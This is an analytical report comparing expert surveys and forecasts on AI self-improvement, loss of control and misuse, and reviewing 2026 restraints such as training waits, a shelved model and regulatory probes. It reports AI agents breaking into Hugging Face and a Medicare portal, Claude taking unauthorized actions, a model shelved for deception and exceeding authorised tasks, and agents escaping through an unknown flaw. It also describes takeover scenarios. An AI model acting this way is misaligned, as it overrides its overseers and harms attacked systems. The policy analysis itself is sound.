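The split may be specific to a few companies. An earlier survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), collected answers from 111 AI experts, about 10 per cent of those invited. The experts fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that humans can control and those who saw it as an agent that humans might not be able to control. The survey did not limit its industry respondents to leading companies, and they answered much as the academics did, while the safety researchers were the outliers.

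Survey respondents rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Safety researchers averaged 1.3, academics 2.9 and industry respondents 2.7. But there were only about ten safety researchers, and most came from a single fellowship programme.

Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew least about the arguments. Of all the experts, 63 per cent had either never heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis behind the worry that an AI would resist correction, or had only heard of it. Field concludes that better communication should start with such concepts. But lack of concern could also explain the lack of knowledge, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

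Even within this survey, small changes in wording greatly affected the answers. Of the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

### Twenty-four risks on one scale

The broadest comparison so far is by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland. They questioned 272 specialists from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds.

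For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for some of the highest risks.

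| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are high partly because "catastrophic" is defined broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the figures also can't be added together, because one event could belong to several categories.

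Weapons and cyberattacks are the clearest case of misuse on the list, and AI pursuing its own goals is the closest to loss of control. Their figures differ by only about four percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent. The figures also come from different groups, because participants rated only the risks they claimed to know about, with 84 claiming expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 125 in AI pursuing its own goals. If specialists tend to worry most about their own subject, the comparison depends on which group worries more.

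The wording may have lowered the figure for loss of control. Some participants objected that AI systems have no goals of their own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them, so a strict reader might not count even that attack as loss of control.

The study's highest-ranked risk, dangerous capabilities, includes self-improvement. The study defines these capabilities as including skill at AI development, deception, cyberattacks, weapons development and the ability of a system to spread copies of itself. The harm can come from malicious people, misaligned systems or system failure. The category therefore contains all three dangers, and the results don't show how much each contributed to its ranking.

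Another question avoided the problem of different specialists rating different risks by asking all 272 participants to pick, from the full list, the three areas that most concerned them for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, picked by 26.8 per cent of participants, followed by concentration of power (23.5 per cent) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1 per cent). This is modest support for misuse as the nearest danger, since almost three-quarters of participants left weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three.

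### Asking for a single worry

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had written AI papers. Its main question on risk, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", let people answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to the survey, 3,718 of which answered this question. Respondents worked in 92 countries, with only 11 per cent in the UK, and more than three-quarters worked at universities or research organisations.

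The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, and an answer could belong to as many as three. No worry dominated.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise how few people named existential risk, and conclude that AI researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. But "existential risk" is a poor measure of concern about the control problem, because the team put alignment and control in a separate category. Together, the two categories make up as much as 7.4 per cent.

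The team also defined "misuse" more broadly than deliberate harm, as incorrect or inappropriate use, which could include a doctor trusting a chatbot's wrong answer. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents gave details, so it was often unclear whether they meant intentional harm.

Malicious use alone, at 10.6 per cent, is still higher than the two control categories combined, at no more than 7.4 per cent, but the gap is much smaller than the contrast with 3.4 per cent suggests. The result also dates from two years before agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and nobody has repeated the question.

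The split between companies and universities did not appear in this survey, and Karanam reports that about the same share of respondents in each named existential risk. Answers differed more according to what respondents expected of future AI. About half of all respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey left undefined, is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5 per cent worried most about alignment or existential risk, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed.

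None of the 51 categories was about AI improving itself. The closest was the speed of development, with 1.6 per cent. Self-improvement was a less prominent topic in 2024 than it is now, and people who feared its consequences may have written about those instead.

### From fifty deaths to 800 million

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered two very different thresholds of harm.

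The lower threshold was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters thought there was a one in four chance it would come by 2031. Multiplying each group's two figures gives a chance of roughly 16 to 18 per cent by then.

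The MIT study's participants put the risk from weapons and cyberattacks alone at 21 per cent, over almost the same period but with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. Both studies also counted $100 billion in losses, but only the MIT study counted damage to things like democracy. Unless that damage explains much of the difference, the MIT specialists were far more pessimistic than the institute's panel.

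The panel most often expected a cyberattack, or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, to cross the lower threshold. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, then transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. An error in a power grid's software need not involve misuse, and it isn't loss of control if engineers can fix it in the usual way. The first AI disaster to kill 50 people could therefore be an ordinary accident that doesn't show which of the three positions is right.

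The higher threshold was an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. The institute asked about two possible futures. In one, AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, it progresses rapidly and by 2030 can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's forecast of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
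|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This is the closest any of the studies comes to measuring what RSI would add to the other dangers. Forecasters explained the difference much as the interviewed researchers had, saying that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. But progress could also be rapid because companies bought more chips, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to self-improvement. The forecasts also do not separate catastrophes caused by misuse from those caused by loss of control.

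Cybercrime showed a different pattern. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. About half of the increase expected with rapid progress would happen even with slow progress. Not all of this crime involves AI, but the forecast fits the argument that misuse does not require another breakthrough.

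### Why the rankings differ

The table shows how each study treated the three dangers.

| Study | Self-improvement | Loss of control | Misuse | Compares all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario survey, 2021 | Only within one scenario | Three options | One option, plus war | No |
| Field and colleagues, interviews | Main subject | One of the "other AI risks" | One of the "other AI risks" | No |
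| Saeri and colleagues | Inside "dangerous capabilities" | Own category | Three categories | No |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Nobody's answers formed a category | Two categories | Several categories | Only if respondents raised them |
| Forecasting Research Institute, ninth wave | Only as faster progress | Not separate | Weapons and cybercrime | No |

RSI came near the top only when researchers asked about it directly. People may overlook it unless someone brings it up, or an hour of conversation about it may make it seem more important. The studies cannot distinguish between these explanations, because none compared similar groups with and without RSI on the list.

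Whether a question is open or fixed can change the apparent level of concern just as much. Field reports that when the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI authors for probabilities, roughly 40 per cent gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance. In the University College London survey, 3.4 per cent named existential risk as their main worry. These findings are compatible, because a researcher who thinks AI has a one in eight chance of ending in catastrophe may still write about fake election videos when asked for a single worry. O'Donovan and colleagues distrust asking for probabilities because it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Their own open question avoids that problem, but it measures what comes to mind first rather than what people think is likely.

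The ranking also depends on the time horizon. In the panel's forecasts for rapid progress, nine-tenths of the risk of losing 10 per cent of humanity this century falls after 2030. A survey that stops at 2030, as the MIT study does, will therefore give more weight to dangers that are already causing harm, such as cyberattacks. Such a survey is suitable for judging which danger is nearest, but not which is greatest.

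People may also rank dangers differently when asked how to allocate resources. In February 2026, ahead of a meeting on existential risk, the organisers asked 59 attendees where their field should put more or less effort. Forty-three wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. The group leaned slightly towards less work on misaligned AI taking over, but they may have thought that this danger already received a larger share of the effort, not that it was less serious. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards less.

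### How far to trust the forecasters

The best test of such forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts.

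Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

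On average, experts had given these four results a probability of 24.6 per cent and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Because the same general improvement in language models lies behind all four, the forecasts are closer to one large mistake about the pace of AI than to four separate ones. That pace is the most important quantity for estimating when self-improvement and loss of control could arrive. Biosecurity forecasters made a similar mistake when they expected AI to pass a virology test years later than it did.

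The experts did better on AI, but over all 38 questions in the tournament, they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. Both also expected too much progress in green technology, so they were not simply biased against change.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the recent trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule. This gives some support to forecasts that extend measured trends in AI research. But the simple rules' success is misleading when it comes to catastrophes. They did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and a rule that assumes no change would never predict the first catastrophe of its kind.

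The most accurate forecasters do not agree about the long-term risks. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about existential risk. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert in the tournament gave human extinction from any cause a 6 per cent chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1 per cent. Another exercise brought together 22 people who disagreed specifically about AI. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

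The panel's separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress are more useful than a single figure because they separate beliefs about speed from beliefs about danger. If slow and rapid progress were the only possible futures and rapid progress had a one in five chance, the experts' answers would imply about a 0.26 per cent chance of losing 10 per cent of humanity by 2030. With a three in five chance of rapid progress, the figure would be 0.63 per cent. A forecaster who underestimated the pace of AI could give less than half the right probability, even if they were right about how dangerous AI would be at each speed.

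AI reached these scores sooner than forecasters expected, but no catastrophe followed. Someone who expected in 2022 that models this capable would be very dangerous might reasonably conclude that a given level of ability is safer than it once seemed. The absence of catastrophe so far is weaker evidence about dangers that require much more capable systems.

The next tournament questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. If he does, both groups will have underestimated AI again, superforecasters more than experts.

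## July to December 2026: what companies and governments chose to restrain

A company that delays a model loses income and perhaps its lead, so it has more at stake than an expert who spends a few minutes answering a survey. The restraints that companies and governments chose in the second half of 2026 are therefore some evidence of which danger they took most seriously. The evidence is imperfect because they also restrain whatever has just embarrassed them or whatever existing law covers.

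### Slowing AI's part in building AI

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation, and agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

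In this argument, the harm expected between March and September 2027 is a failure of control. Self-improvement matters because it would make the swarm capable that soon.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. With today's models, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies to go further and negotiate a joint framework for pacing that outsiders could verify.

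In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for frontier AI companies. It would require them to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. A company would also have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The aim is to prevent fully autonomous recursive self-improvement.

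Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed the main stage of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and that it will delay general releases of new frontier models until its software for detecting misuse improves.

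### How much time a wait would buy

The AI Futures Project, whose forecast dates moved forward in November, ran these measures through its model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the median delays, assuming the wait applies to every improved model until the milestone.

| Length of wait | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
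|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay has much less effect. In the model, it pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model already allowed, which is only slightly behind the new one. Even 126 days is about a third of the shorter period Amodei had hoped for. The two sets of figures come from one model, so their rough agreement adds little evidence that they are right.

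Critics who use simpler arithmetic also find the wait too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of RSI from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. This is longer than the model's 37 days because Häggström assumes that nothing improves during the waits.

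A fixed wait becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up. Fourteen days is about 8 per cent of the gap between models that arrive every six months, but almost half of the gap if they arrive every month. The wait's value also depends on what people find in that time. One of Claude's break-ins happened in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. A 90-day wait starting then would have ended in April, though staff deliberately testing the model might have found the break-in sooner.

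Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates an international slowdown with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and the American lead is much shorter than that. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree more about how hard the control problem is than about whether recursive self-improvement is near.

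### Models held back and incidents under investigation

Other restraints followed failures. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic paused training in some environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its tests. It had previously argued that advancing capabilities did not require an immediate pause as long as it followed its safeguards.

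In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

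Of all the measures, this cancellation is the clearest case of a company giving up a product because of the control problem. Cancelling a release protects customers and the people their agents might affect, but it does not by itself prevent the company's researchers from using the model to build the next one, which is the use that people worried about RSI most want to delay.

Governments have also concentrated on the incidents. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency is looking into possible violations of consumer protection law. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reports that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon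 as December. Since August, the Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These inquiries are weak evidence that officials rank loss of control above self-improving AI. A regulator can investigate a break-in under laws written for other purposes because it has a victim and a date, but nobody has a complaint to file if AI research merely goes faster than people can follow. The Next Web reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* that some lawyers think the European law's research exemption covers the companies' tests. If they are right, the exemption might also protect much of the internal work in which AI builds AI.

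### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

The main new restraint on misuse concerned research into weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about weaknesses their AI had found. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

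In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They said the cryptographic weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause.

This fits the case for misuse as the nearest danger, since the companies expect that somebody would use the findings if they got them. It does not mean that they consider misuse the greatest danger, because they could restrict access to a few documents in a day, while nobody knows how to restrict the general ability to find such weaknesses. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wanted careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

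### Where routine help ends

A speed limit on RSI needs a definition that separates RSI from ordinary work. Amodei concedes that companies have used AI for years to filter data and make chips run more efficiently, and wants a principled line somewhere between that and full RSI. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is looking for such a line with the help of an $875,000 grant. It found no agreement on which signs of self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is meant to produce risk thresholds and procedures for responding when a system crosses one. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who leads the work, asks how to tell routine development from true RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

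An invented example shows why the configuration matters. At one company, the AI proposes changes to a training program and a researcher tests them. At another, the AI tests its own changes overnight and a researcher chooses among the results each morning. At a third, the AI also chooses the best changes and puts them into the next model. All three may use the same AI to write the same share of their code, so neither the AI's ability nor the amount of code it writes would distinguish them.

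Simple definitions of self-improving AI tend to cover too much or too little. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a technical review, counts any process in which an AI system helps modify itself, keeps the changes and then uses the revised version. An invoice-sorting agent that saves a better copy of its own code would qualify. A rule based on Anthropic's narrower definition, which requires full autonomy, would begin to apply only after people were no longer involved in the process.

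Conitzer doubts that requiring a person to approve each step would always be a meaningful check. When software labels a defendant high-risk, even an experienced judge may hesitate to grant bail. A researcher might find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI about the design of its successor.

Measured thresholds are also hard to apply. Nobody can say with confidence whether Anthropic has reached its threshold of a doubled pace, or directly observe the self-sustaining loop that Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate.

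The waiting period would depend on a jump in capability, which is easier to test, but a company could avoid the wait by making many small jumps. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes preventing this by comparing each new version with the last model that completed a wait. If the limit is ten points on some index and a company makes three improvements of four points each, the third triggers the wait. The company would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version it wanted to use, and until the wait ended it could use that version only for safety testing.

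Companies differ in how they classify the danger from automated AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, a 2025 paper, quotes a Google DeepMind policy that describes it as a risk of misuse, in which someone might use a model to build other powerful models unsafely or spread them.

The working group Conitzer joined in October shows how far people are from agreeing on conditions for RSI. Its members filled a spreadsheet with suggestions that ranged from repairing security flaws to preventing the resulting AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they had different outcomes in mind. An AI that is much better at hacking and mathematics would call for stronger computer security, and one that builds and runs its own factories would also need physical limits. If an AI thinks in concepts that people cannot grasp, they may not be able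 to tell whether any of their conditions still hold.

### Two parties and one decision

Some people at that meeting thought of RSI as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by starting but both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer tests this with a small game in which two parties, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start RSI. Starting is worth 1 to the party that starts and nothing to the other. Each project also does expected damage *d* to each party. In the first version, the damage from two projects adds up.

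| | The other party starts | The other party does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 − 2*d* | 1 − *d* |
| **Do not start** | −*d* | 0 |

Suppose *d* is 0.75. If one party starts, the other gets −0.5 by starting too and −0.75 by holding back. If one party holds back, the other gets 0.25 by starting and 0 by holding back. Each party therefore does better by starting, whatever the other does. When both parties reason this way, each ends up with −0.5, although each would have got 0 if both had held back.

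Starting always changes a party's own result by 1 − *d*, so a party does better by starting whenever *d* is below 1. But when *d* is above 0.5, both parties do better if neither starts than if both do. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when *d* is between 0.5 and 1. At 0.25, both gain from RSI. At 1.5, a party hurts itself by starting, whatever the other does. Conitzer says that most people at the meeting would have put the damage much higher than 1.5.

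The second version assumes that RSI is either disastrous whoever starts it or safe for everyone, so a second project adds no damage. At 1.5, a party that expects the other to hold back should hold back too, because starting alone gives it −0.5 instead of 0. But if it expects the other to start, it gets −0.5 by joining and −1.5 by abstaining. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles and the house is flammable, it will burn down anyway, so the other might as well light candles too.

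Companies have given a similar defence for continuing. When Anthropic loosened its safety policy earlier in 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors pressed ahead, according to Fortune (2026). The defence works only if the extra project adds little risk. Conitzer suspects the truth lies between the two versions. If a second project adds half as much damage as the first, starting one after a rival has started is still the better choice as long as *d* is below 2.

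The two versions need different agreements. In the first, with *d* at 0.75, a party gains 0.25 by breaking a promise not to start, so an agreement needs inspectors and a penalty larger than 0.25. In the second, with *d* at 1.5, neither party gains by breaking the promise if the other keeps it, so inspectors who can reassure both sides might be enough. But this assumes that both parties agree about the risk. A party that wrongly believes *d* is 0.25 will start regardless, and the more cautious party then does better by starting too.

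The damage is also fixed in the game, whereas Amodei argues for waiting on the grounds that careful work reduces it. If two months of testing lowered *d* from 1.5 to 0.4, starting afterwards would benefit both parties. Conitzer concludes that people do not understand the risks well enough to quantify them, and that until they do, nobody can say that RSI is safe.

### Limiting access instead of intelligence

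A different proposal would not try to slow the growth of intelligence at all. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that a system's effect on the world depends more on what it knows and what it is able to do. Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, scores intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1. Here "control" means the actions open to the AI, not people's control over it. The system's competence is then:

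I × K × C + K × C + C

An AI that scores 0.9 for intelligence, 0.5 for knowledge and 0.2 for control has a competence of 0.09 + 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.39. Halving its intelligence would reduce that total by about 12 per cent, and halving its control would reduce it by 50 per cent. Control has the larger effect because the formula multiplies every term by it, so the example illustrates Luuk's position but is not evidence for it.

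The simulations offer somewhat more support. In them, agents looked for improvements by testing one hypothesis at a time. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses, but a test took every agent the same amount of time. An agent that deliberately picked a good hypothesis 90 per cent of the time could therefore be at most nine times as fast as one that did so 10 per cent of the time. Even an agent that always picked a good hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as they are in the physical world, compared with 9.4 when tests were 100 times faster.

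Luuk also made ten of the hundred possible discoveries require slow authorisation. With fast digital tests, this cut the more intelligent agent's advantage from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. That agent wasted little time on bad ideas, so the compulsory delays took up a larger share of its total time than of the less intelligent agent's.

The assumption that intelligence never shortens a test is doubtful, since a clever researcher may find a quicker experiment or replace the test with a calculation. Luuk also accepts that the protection is weaker where everything is digital, and recommends designs that "put physics in the loop". Much AI research is digital, so this seriously weakens any argument for worrying less about RSI. The limits on access are more useful against misuse and present-day control failures, because they apply to agents at any level of ability. But people have to enforce them, and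 the agents that attacked Hugging Face had got out through a flaw nobody knew about.

In practice, the two approaches overlap. A waiting period before a model may work on its successor is a compulsory authorisation delay, applied where AI research would otherwise be fastest.

### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Sceptics had suspected Anthropic's motives since June, when it called for a slowdown days after confidentially filing for a stock market listing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes the timing. The computer scientist Mark Riedl, quoted in Scientific American, wrote that the big companies were jumping on the recursive self-improvement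 "hype train".

Anthropic's record gives critics another reason for suspicion. The company previously lobbied to limit the government's power to intervene, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *Anthropic推迟下一代AI模型训练至明年1月 呼吁立法限制AI自我进化*. A spokesperson said its position on regulating before harm occurs had changed in recent years. But a self-interested proposal can still reduce risk, so it is more useful to ask which companies each rule would burden.

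Amodei's law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Some other AI bills exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, though according to Lawfare, startups dispute whether this spares them the cost of compliance. Risk assessments and resident evaluators would be a greater burden for a small company that had just reached the frontier than for Anthropic. A power to block unsafe models might also burden the small company more, if only companies with large safety teams could produce enough evidence to satisfy the regulator.

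The waiting period could weaken leading companies instead of protecting them. If it covered only models more capable than any already in use, a company two months behind could catch up while the leader waited. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the leader would risk losing much of its advantage. This helps explain why Anthropic has accepted a 14-day wait on its own but wants a law before it waits 60 or 90 days. Any such law is uncertain. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may resist.

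### Protections that conflict

Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, helps against all three dangers. It can keep the model from thieves who would misuse it, make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere, and stop a careless rival from using it to build a stronger successor. Outside testing can also serve several purposes. In June, Amodei had already proposed mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

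Releasing models publicly could reduce the danger from self-improving AI but increase the danger of misuse. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants to forbid companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Millions of users would find faults that a company's testers miss, but some would also try to do harm. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarises the reply to this concern about misuse as taking the smaller risk before the larger one. A company that does not trust its safeguards against misuse should certainly not trust the model to build its successor.

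That ordering is sensible if misuse of the model would do limited damage. It is much less safe if the model could help somebody start an epidemic, because a release cannot be undone once that person has the instructions. Anthropic is withholding general releases because of the risk of misuse, but the 14-day rule still allows it to use an unreleased model for AI research two weeks after training. Under Patel's rule, weak safeguards against misuse would also delay recursive self-improvement.

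Secrecy about cryptographic weaknesses involves a similar trade-off. It keeps attackers from learning about the weaknesses, but it leaves fewer people to fix them, and an AI with access to a company's files might find them anyway.

During Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. The company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, many with its models' help, so forbidding this work could leave flaws open to thieves and escaping AI agents. But if the new model is misaligned, it will be working on the company's defences before anyone has had the full 14 days to detect the problem.
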